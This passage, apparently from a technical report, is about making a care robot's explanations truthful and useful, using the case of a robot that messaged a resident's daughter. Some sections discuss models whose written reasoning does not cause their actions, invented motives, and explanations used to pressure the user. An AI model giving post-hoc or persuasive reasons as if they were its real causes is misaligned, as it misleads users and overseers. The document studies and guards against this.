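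Some models' actions follow their written reasoning more closely. Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a simulated car. In one scene, it was about to drive through a junction because it had described the wrong traffic light. When they replaced its text with a correct description of the yellow arrow for its lane, the planned path changed and the car slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult driving clips, a program that corrected the model's reasoning as it wrote reduced the share with collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%.

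Yet Alpamayo 1.5 did badly when Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of real roads. Its text and its planned path both responded properly to the hazard in only 4.6% of cases, and the best of the four models reached 7.6%. In one scene, its text described yielding to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down. None of the models had been trained on AI-edited pictures, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary driving. It still shows that a model's actions can match its text in one set of tests but not in another.

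Foutter and colleagues add that even perfect agreement between the text and the movement would not prove that the text caused the movement. The model could compute the movement some other way and generate a matching explanation alongside it.

Speeding up this type of robot can also weaken the connection between its reasoning and its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test that stops a robot model partway through its reasoning, makes it choose an action, and measures how far that action is from the one it chooses after reasoning in full. A small difference suggests that the rest of the reasoning hardly mattered. A faster version, which writes its reasoning separately from acting, generally had lower faithfulness scores, probably because the text lagged behind what the robot was doing.

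### When a language model chose to tell her daughter

Suppose a language model, not a set of weights, made the choice at 19:00. Before sending the message, it wrote: "She has refused an essential tablet twice. Missing it could harm her. Her daughter should know." The developer saved this text in the log.

If the module says, "I told your daughter because missing the tablet could harm you," it presents the text written before the message as the cause of sending it. A more careful answer would be, "Before I sent the message, I wrote that missing the tablet could harm you. I can't confirm that this was why I sent it." The log fully supports this answer, but Mrs Hall may find it evasive.

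The developer can look for the cause with a version of the hint test. Perhaps the daughter told the robot last week, "I always want to know if Mum won't take something." Because language models can give different results from the same input, the developer runs the saved model on the 19:00 facts 20 times with that remark and 20 times without it. If it sends the message 18 times with the remark and 3 times without, the remark strongly influenced the decision, even though it doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish would show whether the decision depended on it at all.

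Asking the model for its reasons the next morning cannot replace these tests. The model would generate a new explanation from whatever records the module gave it, just as it would for a decision made by other software. If those records contained only the facts and the action, the explanation would be a guess.

*Do What You Say* (Karnik et al., 2025) describes a different design, in which the system selects candidate movements that follow a written plan. If Mrs Hall's robot had to carry out whichever option its written plan named, the module could truthfully say, "I sent the message because it was in my written plan." But she could then ask why the plan included the message, and the reasons the model gave could still be invented.

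### Safeguards and what they cost

The most useful safeguard is to require the language model to cite a log entry for every claim. The model returns the entry numbers with each sentence, and the module removes them before the robot speaks. This works only if the log contains the real reasons, and it makes answers drier. The model can also cite an entry that does not support the sentence. For example, it could cite the entry for the second refusal to support "I was worried about you."

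The module therefore needs a checker that rejects unsupported sentences. Ordinary code can compare times, names and numbers with the log, and it can reject words for feelings, such as "worried", because the log never contains feelings. A second language model can judge the rest, but it will make mistakes. Karnik and colleagues built a checker for the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA that missed 16.4% of incorrect texts and wrongly flagged 13.4% of correct ones. At those rates, about one in six invented motives would reach Mrs Hall. If the errors were independent, the checker would also reject at least one sentence of the supported four-sentence answer about 44% of the time. A home robot's checker might make fewer mistakes, because comparing a sentence with a short log is probably easier than comparing a description with a camera image.

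Such error rates also depend on the judge used to label texts as correct or incorrect. The checker for Alpamayo 1.5 caught 86.4% of incorrect texts when Claude Opus 5 supplied the labels, and 71.2% in a smaller sample labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer should have people label some of the robot's own answers before relying on a checker.

Checking also takes time. Correcting the text while the driving model wrote it increased the model's running time by about 81%. For the robot arm, the corrected version needed about 4.4 seconds for every ten movement steps, even on a data-centre processor. A module that checks only spoken answers would not slow the robot's movements, but the robot could not start speaking until the checker had finished.

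Correcting a robot's reasoning can make its explanations more misleading. Karnik and colleagues raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the model's success rate stayed at about 78%. The corrected text described the scene better but was still a poor guide to what the arm would do. A listener would therefore have more reason to trust the text without learning any more about why the robot acted.

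For explanations about medicines, falls and messages to other people, fixed templates are safer than wording generated by a language model. The module could fill in "At [time] I messaged [person] because I recorded [number] refusals of [medicine] and my settings ranked that option highest." This approach resembles the predicate dictionary for BDI agents, and nobody has to check the explanation for invented motives, though it can still repeat a misheard refusal. Someone must also write and translate a template for each type of event, and a template can't answer an unexpected follow-up such as "Would you have told my son instead?" The language model can answer follow-up questions about less serious matters, such as why the robot moved a chair.

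Finally, the module must be able to answer "I don't know why." The developer has to build this in as a valid result, because a language model told to "explain why you sent the message" will usually produce a reason. The module should give this answer when no log entry supports a reason or when the checker has rejected every attempt. It should also distinguish a missing record from a failed search, since Bärmann and colleagues' system often had the information and did not find it. After a failed search, "I can't find the reason in my records" is more accurate, and the care manager then knows to look in the full log.

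Too many such answers would make the module useless. Improving the log is a better way to reduce them than loosening the checker, which a developer could be tempted to do. If Mrs Hall's robot often can't explain its messages, the likely cause is that it isn't logging something about how it chooses them, or that a language model is making choices the developer could have written as readable rules.

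## Designing the interface for non-technical users

Even with a complete log and a strict checker, a robot's explanations can fail Mrs Hall because she doesn't realise she can ask for them, can't hear them or can't act on them. Most research on these problems has studied younger people who watched videos or filled in questionnaires. The main studies with older adults tested spoken corrections and reminder signals, which only partly resemble a question like "Why did you tell my daughter?"

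### How a person asks

Koeman and colleagues put their prototype's buttons on a screen. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, Stange and Kopp (2023) consider buttons more reliable, though more disruptive, than letting the robot guess when someone is confused. A large physical button would also work when speech recognition fails and remind Mrs Hall that she is allowed to ask.

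Users may need reminding that they can ask the robot to explain itself. Stange and Kopp report that participants in an earlier study hesitated to request explanations even though the researchers had told them to. In *Conversational Interfaces for Explainable AI*, Jentzsch, Höhn and Hochgeschwender asked seven computer scientists to find out by text message what a Pepper robot could do, while a hidden person wrote the replies. Only one asked, "What can you do?" The others hinted, asked about particular abilities or just chatted.

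Mrs Hall may never use the word "why" either. She might complain, "My daughter's been on the phone about my tablets," and a module that responds only to questions will miss it. A better module would reply, "I messaged her about your tablet last night. Would you like to know why?"

Speech is the easiest way to question the robot from an armchair. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) summarises research on older adults' use of voice interfaces, which weighs this convenience against privacy, errors and discomfort. Anyone else in the room can hear both the question and the answer. A touch screen is more private and lets Mrs Hall read at her own pace, provided that she can see and reach it. The robot should offer both, and both should draw on the same log entries so that the spoken and written explanations agree.

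### Which action "that" refers to

At the 2,000 decisions a day assumed earlier, the robot makes one about every 43 seconds. If Mrs Hall presses the button at breakfast and the module explains the latest decision, she will probably learn about something routine, such as why the robot steered round a chair, instead of the decision she was asking about.

The first robot that Stange and Kopp describe could explain only what it was doing at the time. A user study showed that people also needed to ask about the past, so their group added software that picks out the verb and any words about time in a question, searches the robot's memory of events and scores the entries it finds. If Mrs Hall asks, "Why did you ring my daughter last night?", the words "last night" and "my daughter" lead to the 19:00 message, although the robot sent a text instead of ringing.

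A button press doesn't show which action the user is asking about, so the screen could list the last few actions that affected somebody, such as sending a message or skipping a reminder, and leave out routine movements such as steering around a chair.

If two entries fit Mrs Hall's question, the module can ask, "Do you mean the message to your daughter at seven o'clock?" It can't count on a reply, because Jentzsch and colleagues found that people often ignored the robot's questions. If she hasn't replied after a pause, it should explain the more likely action and name it in the answer, so that she can tell if the guess was wrong.

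### When the robot should speak first

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots in seven types of situation, including successes, errors and things the robot couldn't do, and asked them to rate how the robot should respond. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot had acted normally and successfully. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. People's general attitude to robots did not correlate significantly with the responses they wanted, so a developer can probably start with rules based on the situation and leave personality aside.

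Gestures don't seem to remove the need for an explanation. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 online participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. They wanted an explanation after all six versions of the failure, including those in which the robot shook its head. If it shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

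*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* presents two algorithms for BDI agents based on the idea of explaining surprises. The algorithms draw on a survey of 33 students, researchers and academic staff, 70% of them aged 25 to 34, who read about a robot doing kitchen chores. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to move cups from the table to the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. One extra point would therefore raise a 50% probability of wanting an explanation to about 77%.

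The algorithms work as follows:

1. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user would expect next. Going through a door, for example, is on the list for opening it.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, it compares each action with the one before. If the action isn't on the list, the robot marks it for explanation.
3. The robot adds the marked action to the list, so it won't explain the same sequence again.
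4. Before it carries out a marked action, it collects the conditions that led it to adopt the plan, including those of any larger plan.
5. It looks for the next action that will change one of those conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher door is closed, and the action that changes it is opening the door. The robot can therefore say that it is going to the dishwasher to open it because the door is closed. The list can start empty, so that the robot explains every new sequence once, or a developer can fill in obvious pairs. Each user can have a separate list, since someone who gave an order knows more than someone who walked in later.

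Mrs Hall's robot would need changes to the published procedure, which compares only actions within the same plan and so would never explain a plan that consists of one message. If the robot also compared the message with the reminder before it, it could announce at 19:00, "You've refused an essential tablet twice and I can reach your daughter, so I'm going to message her." However, it would then add messages to the list and send the next one without an announcement. That is sensible for dishwashers, but Mrs Hall should know each time the robot tells someone about her health. The robot should therefore announce every message to another person, even when messages are on the list.

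The announcement also leaves out the weights, because they are not among the plan's conditions. A developer who wants them in the explanation has to add them. The researchers ran both algorithms in a simulated household robot but had not yet tested the resulting explanations on users.

Another drawback of waiting for surprises is that a new user doesn't yet know what is normal, as Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) point out in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*. They recommend treating her as a novice and first explaining what the robot is for and what it can and can't do. Mrs Hall's robot should therefore tell her on its first day that it may message her daughter after two refusals.

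Users sometimes need to know what the robot is doing more than why. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024) reports that some residents needed spoken updates because the robot moved slowly through parts of the home that they couldn't easily see. Updates like "I'm in the kitchen, looking for your glasses" would prevent many "why" questions.

### How much to say first

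In the same kitchen survey, participants rated six types of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| A general goal | 1.59 |
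| A specific action | 1.53 |

"I was looking after your health" gives only a general goal, so Mrs Hall would probably find it as useless as the participants found the fifth type. The table also shows that more information isn't always better, although it only reports opinions about usefulness.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured whether explanations helped people to solve a problem. Their simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and something went wrong. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a solution, first without explanations and then with one of four types, while a comparison group never got any. For an object hidden behind something else, the four types were:

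- the failed action: the robot could not find the object;
- the failed action and the circumstances: it could not find the object because the object was hidden from view;
- the last completed action and the failed action: it had finished scanning but could not find the object;
- all of these together.

People were better at finding the cause of a fault when the explanation included the circumstances than when it gave only actions or when there was no explanation. Including the circumstances also helped them choose the right solution. Including the last completed action helped compared with no explanation, but this is weaker evidence that it adds much once the circumstances are given. Explanations with both were particularly valuable for faults that people couldn't see from outside, such as a software error.

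For this experiment, Das and colleagues recruited 70 participants online, with an average age of 35. They wanted novices, so they excluded ten others who had identified every fault without help.

They then trained a neural network to write the full version. In a simulated office not used in training, its explanations matched the correct wording exactly in about 82% of cases. A second set of 41 online participants, with an average age of 39, did about as well with the network's explanations as with handwritten ones. However, each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The team had also picked the best of ten trained networks by their results on the same office simulations, which biases the results in the method's favor.

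If a fetching robot tells Mrs Hall, "I reached the kitchen, but I can't pick up the tablet box because the kettle is in front of it," she can move the kettle or ask someone else to. She wouldn't know to do this if the robot said only, "I couldn't bring your tablets."

### Mrs Hall's answer in three layers

An explanation of the message needs the same sort of detail as an explanation of a kettle in the way, but it has more parts. The module can give it in layers, first one sentence, then the deciding reason, then the record. Stange and Kopp describe a robot that worked similarly, adding a more complex causal explanation when the user asked it to elaborate. In the table, Mrs Hall asks for the explanation at breakfast, and the robot uses the settings from the log.

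| Layer | Mrs Hall | Good version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | "Why did you tell my daughter?" | "I understood you to refuse your tablet twice last night, and with my present settings that means I message her." | "I was worried about you, and she'd want to know. Will you take it now?" |
| Deciding reason | "But I'd said no." | "My settings give preventing harm twice the weight of your own choice. That put telling her ahead of accepting your answer or reminding you again. Your care manager approved those settings on 2 March." | "Option one scored +1 and the others −1, given *h* = 2, *a* = 1 and *g* = 1." |
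| Record | "Show me." | "At 18:00 I heard, 'No, I don't want it.' At 18:30 I heard, 'I said no.' At 19:00 I wrote to your daughter, 'Your mother has refused her 18:00 tablet twice.' You can listen to the recordings." | "It's all in your care plan. You agreed to it." |

The good first sentence takes about ten seconds to say. It leaves out the weights but mentions the settings, so even if Mrs Hall stops listening there, she knows that the refusals weren't the only reason for what the robot did and that someone could change the settings.

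In the poor version, the log fully supports only the second answer, which is also the one she is least likely to understand. The last answer refers to an agreement that isn't in the log.

Mrs Hall should be able to reach the next layer by asking "Why?" again, pressing the button a second time or touching "More" on the screen. If she didn't catch the first sentence and says "Pardon?", the module must repeat it, because a longer answer will only make things worse.

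### What she can do after the answer

Mrs Hall may now want to correct the robot, object to what it did or change what it will do next time. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take the last of these seriously. Its 21 participants, aged 18 to 34, imagined using four types of household robot and rated how much control they would feel they had on a five-point scale. Compared with a robot that the user operated directly, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for one that acted on its own but followed the user's programming, and about 1.9 points lower for one that acted on its own and followed the manufacturer's programming.

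Participants also wanted more control as tasks became riskier, for example when the robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. The survey was small and asked young adults about robots they had never used. Still, Mrs Hall's robot is closer to the arrangement that made people feel less in control. It acts on its own under settings that a care manager approved, and explaining those settings to her doesn't give her any say over them.

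The robot must also be clear about what has changed, as a study with much older participants shows. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community. A Stretch 3 robot scratched their arms, fed them applesauce and wiped their forearms with a dry cloth. Participants could tell the robot to move, speed up or press harder, and a language model turned their words into changes about 1.7 seconds later.

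Each person tried three versions for each task. One made the change and confirmed it aloud, or asked a question if the request was unclear. Another made the change silently. The third paused as if it had listened and then carried on as before.

Participants found the talking version more interactive than the silent one, were more confident that it had understood them, and could tell more easily what had changed. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful with it. When the researchers asked afterwards, all of the participants preferred the talking version and valued its questions, which followed 17% of what they said. They disagreed about its confirmations. One participant found them reassuring but thought they could become annoying over time.

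The version that ignored requests produced the most worrying result. People noticed when it ignored a request to scratch somewhere else. But when the robot wiped their arm, they rated the task about equally successful whether or not it had adjusted the pressure, and some reported feeling changes that never happened.

A weight in the robot's settings is much harder to perceive than pressure on the arm. If Mrs Hall says "Don't tell my daughter again" and the robot says "All right", she will naturally believe the setting has changed. If only the care manager can change it, the robot should say, "I've sent your request to your care manager. Until the settings change, I'll still message your daughter after two refusals."

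The robot should handle corrections with similar care. Suppose Mrs Hall says she had already taken the tablet from another packet. The robot can't confirm this, so it should add her statement to the log and keep the original entry. It should also offer to send her daughter a second message, because a correction stored only in the robot won't reassure anyone who read the first message. If Mrs Hall simply thinks the message was wrong, the robot should record that as an objection and tell her who will read it.

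Before anyone changes a setting, the module can preview the effect with the "what would you do if" function. If the weight on autonomy were raised from 1 to 2, accepting the refusal would win by +1 to −1, which is what Mrs Hall wants. But in the earlier fall example, calling for help and leaving her on the floor would tie at 0 on preventing harm and autonomy, so the preview should include that case too.

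### Hearing, sight and memory

*What Does a Meow Mean?* (Chi, Rébola and Malle, 2026) tested how well older adults understood a robot cat that cannot speak and instead uses meows and purrs, flashing lights and small icons on its collar. In an online experiment, 315 people over 65 saw the cat in nine situations and wrote down what they thought it meant. Everyone saw the lights. Some people also got both sounds and icons, while others got only icons or only sounds, to imitate hearing or sight loss.

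When the cat's reminder to take medicine used only an icon of some pills, 85% of people understood it, compared with 41% when it used only meows and 62% when it used both. Across all nine situations, the median was 70% with only icons, 41% with only sounds and 62% with both. The sounds were generally less helpful than the icons, except when the cat expressed a strong feeling. Without icons, 88% understood its purring when someone stroked it, but only 6% understood the single purr it gave when someone picked it up.

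Designers often repeat a message through several senses so that everyone can receive it. These results suggest that an extra signal may confuse people who would have understood the original message, unless the signal means something by itself. For Mrs Hall's robot, it is probably safest to speak the explanation and show the same words in large type, without chimes or coloured lights that she has to learn. Someone who can't read the screen should be able to hear the record one entry at a time.

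Users can also read a light in a way the designer never intended. Before the main experiment, Chi and colleagues showed an earlier version to four people at a care home, one of whom had a severe hearing impairment. The medicine reminder included a flashing blue light, which immediately made all four think of a medical emergency. The later version used red for medicine. Testing with four people was enough to find the problem, which is a good reason to try explanations on a few residents before running a larger study.

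Neither Chi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues set out to study memory loss, so any advice for someone like Brian Marquis has to be inferred from how the software works. The surprise algorithm relies on people remembering an explanation after hearing it once. For Brian, the robot should delete entries from the list after a day, or even an hour, and explain again. It should avoid saying "As I told you yesterday", because he can't remember yesterday and the reminder may upset him. One short sentence about what is happening now, such as "It's time to wash, and your towel is by the sink", will often help him more than the reason for a past action. Brenda can ask for the longer explanation, within any limits the couple agreed on while Brian could still take part in the decision.

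### When a relative asks about the resident

People will use an explanation module to find out about each other. One of the seven participants in Jentzsch and colleagues' study asked Pepper whether a particular colleague was in his office, then whether it could take a picture of the office and send it. Others tried to get details of the building's security system. These participants were researchers who chatted with Pepper for 15 to 20 minutes at work, whereas a daughter worried about her parent would have a stronger motive and much more time.

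The specification for Mrs Hall's robot lets her daughter ask only about messages she herself received. The answer to a permitted question can still disclose too much. If the daughter asks why the robot messaged her, it can repeat that her mother refused the 18:00 tablet twice and say that the settings favoured telling her. If it added "because it's for her heart", it would disclose a diagnosis that the original message left out. The module should therefore filter the reasons for each listener before it words the answer.

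Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Suppose the daughter asks every evening whether her mother took the tablet. If the robot says "yes" on good days and "I can't discuss that" on bad ones, she will soon work out what the second answer means. The robot therefore has to give the same refusal every time. The daughter can also infer from the absence of a message that her mother probably hasn't refused twice. No wording can prevent that, and Mrs Hall should know this when she agrees to the arrangement.

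Answering Mrs Hall's own questions can expose what her daughter told the robot. In one version of the case, the robot told the daughter partly because she had said the week before that she always wanted to know. A faithful explanation would have to reveal that remark, which the daughter may have thought was confidential. Hiding it from Mrs Hall would be wrong because it affected her so directly. The robot should warn her daughter when she makes such a remark: "I may take that into account, and your mother can ask me about it."

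If Mrs Hall asks her question while a neighbour is in the room and the robot answers aloud, the neighbour will hear about her medicine. She could choose a setting that keeps health details on the screen unless she asks the robot to read them aloud.

### What the robot can say about itself

People often expect robots to explain themselves much as people do. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts such explanations by what they attribute to the robot, including knowledge, desires, perceptions and feelings. One explanation for a very human-looking robot was that it "was fed up of being inside". A module trained to imitate explanations like this would make a robot claim to be bored or worried.

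Without any words for mental states, the robot would be almost impossible to understand. A workable rule is to allow such a word only when it stands for something in the log. "I noticed" can refer to a sensor reading, "I understood" to the classification of what Mrs Hall said, and "I expected" to a predicted outcome. A BDI agent can say "I wanted" if it had the goal. "I was worried" fails this test, which matters because Mrs Hall may forgive a worried friend for something she would rightly complain about to a care company.

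Apologies are less clear-cut. "I'm sorry" is partly a convention, and few people would think a robot that said it after bumping into a chair felt regret. If the robot sent Mrs Hall's daughter a mistaken message, "That message was wrong, and I've sent your daughter a correction" would help Mrs Hall more than an apology.

The word "I" can mislead too. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) notes that researchers often have a hidden person control a robot, and that critics say this deceives the user. If someone at a care company typed the message to Mrs Hall's daughter, "I messaged her" would conceal who made the decision. The robot should say that a member of staff sent it, and give the person's name or role.

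### When an explanation becomes pressure

Explanations can affect both how well people understand an action and how they judge it. Stange and Kopp describe an online study in which 97 people watched six videos of surprising robot behaviour together with the robot's explanations. Three of the four behaviours that people had considered undesirable became significantly more acceptable once the robot had explained them. That may be reasonable, since a good reason should influence people's judgement. But a developer who kept whichever wording drew the fewest objections would gradually turn the module into a tool for persuasion.

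Papagni and Koeszegi's approach carries a similar risk. They argue that no explanation is perfect, and that an explanation succeeds when the robot and the person agree that it is plausible, which may take several exchanges. These exchanges are useful because they let Mrs Hall say what she doesn't follow. But if her agreement were the only goal, the module could keep offering reasons until she accepted one. The module should give only reasons that the log supports, and the exchanges should change only the wording and the amount of detail.

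The temptation to persuade the user instead of explaining is greatest with medicine, because the robot has a goal that Mrs Hall doesn't share. Yang and colleagues use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for a robot that acts for the user's benefit when she may not know about or agree with its aim. Suppose the robot says, "I told your daughter because she'd be heartbroken if you ended up in hospital." If her daughter's feelings played no part in the scores the robot used to choose its action, the statement is an attempt to make Mrs Hall take the tablet rather than an explanation.

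She may still want to know what happens if she doesn't take the tablet, and withholding that would be unkind. The robot should finish answering her question and then offer the information separately: "Would you like to hear what your care plan says about this tablet?" If she says no, it should not raise the subject again until the next dose is due.

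## Testing whether explanations are true and useful

A developer has to test truth and usefulness separately, because an explanation can have one without the other. If the robot tells Mrs Hall only that it could reach her daughter, the explanation can be true but useless to her. A simple rule that imitates a neural network can help her predict the robot on most evenings, even though it is a false explanation of how the network works. The developer can test truth with only saved decisions and a computer, but needs people to test usefulness.

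### Replaying a decision without the stated cause

To test whether the two refusals caused the message, the developer can rerun the 19:00 decision without them, using the log and the saved software, with outgoing messages switched off. The hint tests on language models used the same idea. The steps are:

1. Replay the decision with nothing changed. The robot should choose to message the daughter again. If its software involves chance, replay every version about 20 times and compare how often it sends the message.
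2. Remove the cause that the explanation named, leave everything else as it was, and replay. If the explanation is true, the action should normally change.
3. Put the cause back, change something that should not matter, such as whether the curtains were open, and replay. The action should stay the same.

The third step detects a robot whose decisions are so unstable that almost any edit changes them. Such a robot would pass the second step no matter which causes its explanations named.

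Removing a cause means replacing it with something else. Instead of refusing the tablet at 18:30, Mrs Hall could have taken it, said nothing or left the room, and the robot might respond differently to each. The developer should choose the replacement before seeing any results, and preferably try two. Replacement weights should be chosen just as carefully. If the explanation is that preventing harm has twice the weight of autonomy, the obvious replacement is equal weights. Telling the daughter and accepting the refusal then both score 0, so the result of the replay depends on how the software breaks ties.

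One replay tests only one explanation. Suppose the developer draws 40 decisions at random from the log, removes the stated cause from each, and finds that the action changes in 34. That is 85%, but another 40 decisions would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% Wilson interval estimates the range in which the true rate is likely to lie. If *p* is the proportion, *n* is the number of decisions and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

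(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 34 out of 40, this gives

(0.898 ± 0.121) / 1.096

or about 71% to 93%. The module might be naming a real cause more than nine times in ten, or only about seven times in ten.

A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable near 100%. If all 40 actions changed, it would give a range from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that failure is impossible, while the Wilson interval would be 91% to 100%. Both formulas assume a random sample, so the result means little if the developer picked the decisions or half of them came from the same evening.

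A replay also starts from what the robot believed, so it can't show whether the robot misheard a reply. Someone has to check a sample of the robot's beliefs against the audio clips while the robot still has the clips.

### When a second cause was enough on its own

Some of the six explanations that failed may be true. Suppose Mrs Hall's robot also messages her daughter if Mrs Hall misses dinner, and that on this evening she refused the tablet twice and missed dinner. The table shows what the robot does in each replay.

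| Refused twice | Missed dinner | Does the robot message her daughter? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes (the actual evening) |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The explanation "because you refused twice" fails the test because removing the refusals does not stop the message, even though two refusals were enough to trigger the message. To find such cases, the developer removes both causes and then restores only the refusals. If the message stops and then returns, the refusals were sufficient. The developer should decide in advance how to look for second causes, because a long enough search could find an excuse for almost any failure. If four of the six failures had a second sufficient cause, the score would rise to 38 out of 40, or 95%, with an interval of about 83% to 99%.

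Mrs Hall still needs a better explanation in these cases. She would wrongly take "because you refused twice" to mean that the robot would have kept quiet if she had taken the tablet. The module should say, "You refused your tablet twice and you missed dinner. I would have messaged her for either reason."

Even this check can pass a false explanation. If the software looks for missed meals first and sends the message as soon as it finds one, it never checks the tablets. All four rows of the table stay the same, but the refusals played no part in the decision. A BDI agent's trace would show which plan the robot used. With a neural network, the developer would have to intervene in its internal activity, as in the steering experiments, and might not get a clear answer.

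### Asking people to predict, catch and overrule the robot

Under the draft IEEE standard, an assessor checks only whether each required feature is present. But Winfield and colleagues also say what transparency should achieve for the user of a care robot, which is that she can begin to predict what it might do in different circumstances. The developer can measure this, along with two other abilities that matter in a home:

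- **Prediction.** Participants see a new evening up to 19:00, without an explanation, and say what the robot will do.
- **Spotting mistakes.** They see what it did on several evenings, with explanations, and say whether it got anything wrong.
- **Overruling.** They decide whether to let each action stand.

The scoring must not reward people for just agreeing with the robot. If the robot is right on 15 of 20 evenings, someone who always agrees scores 75% without understanding anything. The developer should report separately how many mistakes people overruled and how many correct decisions they accepted.

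The mistakes should be factual, such as a misheard reply or an out-of-date care plan. There is no agreed answer on whether Mrs Hall's safety should outweigh her autonomy, so participants' responses to that question can't be marked right or wrong. For such cases, the developer can first ask participants which duty they would put first, then test whether the explanations help them identify the decisions that conflict with their own priorities.

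*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 150 people that included a prediction test. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations. Participants watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw live displays of the robot's planned steps, the forces on its gripper, or both. The fifth group read a short summary at the end of each video.

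Everyone then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterwards, they watched a new attempt without explanations and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

| Explanation | Average trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
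| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The written summary ranked last for trust, but people who had read it predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people who had seen only the videos. A developer who measured only trust would have rejected the summary. The trust ratings are also hard to judge because everyone had seen one success and one failure, so a rating of 83 was not obviously more accurate than one of 70.

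Showing the forces did not significantly improve either measure, although the robot relied heavily on sensing force to open the hardest bottle. Showing only the steps worked almost as well as showing both. People can therefore come to trust an explanation that leaves out much of what the robot used to succeed.

### Why trust and satisfaction scores cannot replace these tests

Trust and satisfaction scores are much easier to collect, since a questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no marking sheet. The two also tend to rise and fall together, so high scores on both are weaker evidence than two independent results would be. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between people's satisfaction with an assistive robot's explanations and their trust in it.

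Trust can also rise without understanding improving as much. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied an optimisation program with 213 people. Overall trust rose whether the explanation was a picture, a set of rules or ordinary text, but ratings of how understandable and predictable the program was did not improve consistently.

The timing of a test also affects its result. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time if it did. A questionnaire given only straight after the refusal would have missed this benefit. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that an early effect of explanations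 faded over several trials. The researchers detected changes in participants' trust by giving them a second task to do at the same time, but survey answers did not reveal these changes.

Trust also depends on how well the robot has worked. A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, describes a study in which older adults liked a sociable robot but trusted it much less after it made a medication error. If Mrs Hall's trust fell after such an error, the explanation module might still be working correctly.

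### Winikoff's experiment with people

Winikoff tested the explanations from his goal-plan trees in an online survey that drew 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks and another 27 whose answers to different trust questions were too inconsistent. That left 104 people in three groups: one received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none.

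Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. In one, the pancake robot has no mixer, so it mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation gives only the missing mixer as the reason. The full explanation adds that the robot wants to make pancake mix and pancakes, which readers could probably have guessed.

After the third situation for each machine, participants answered questions about how much they trusted it. The table shows the median scores out of 5.

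| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

Winikoff's paper is inconsistent about the medians for full explanations. One passage gives 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another gives them the other way round. Full explanations rank last for both machines either way.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both machines, but neither type differed significantly from no explanation. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but his statistical test did not show this. People were also asked whether the system had done what it should, and their answers are better evidence of harm. In two of the six situations, when the robot flipped a pancake and when the drone went to recharge, people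 who read full explanations were significantly less likely to think it had than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated.

People did not always prefer the explanations that raised their trust. When participants compared both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the others. For the flipped pancake, the contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula, because the software had compared flipping with tossing the pancake in the air. Winikoff thinks readers may have had another alternative in mind. If they were wondering why the robot didn't wait, they needed the full explanation, which included the fact that the first side was ready.

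An error in the drone's explanations may also have affected the results. In two of its situations, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation described its task as guiding a responder. The contrastive versions left the task out, so they may have gained some trust by avoiding the error.

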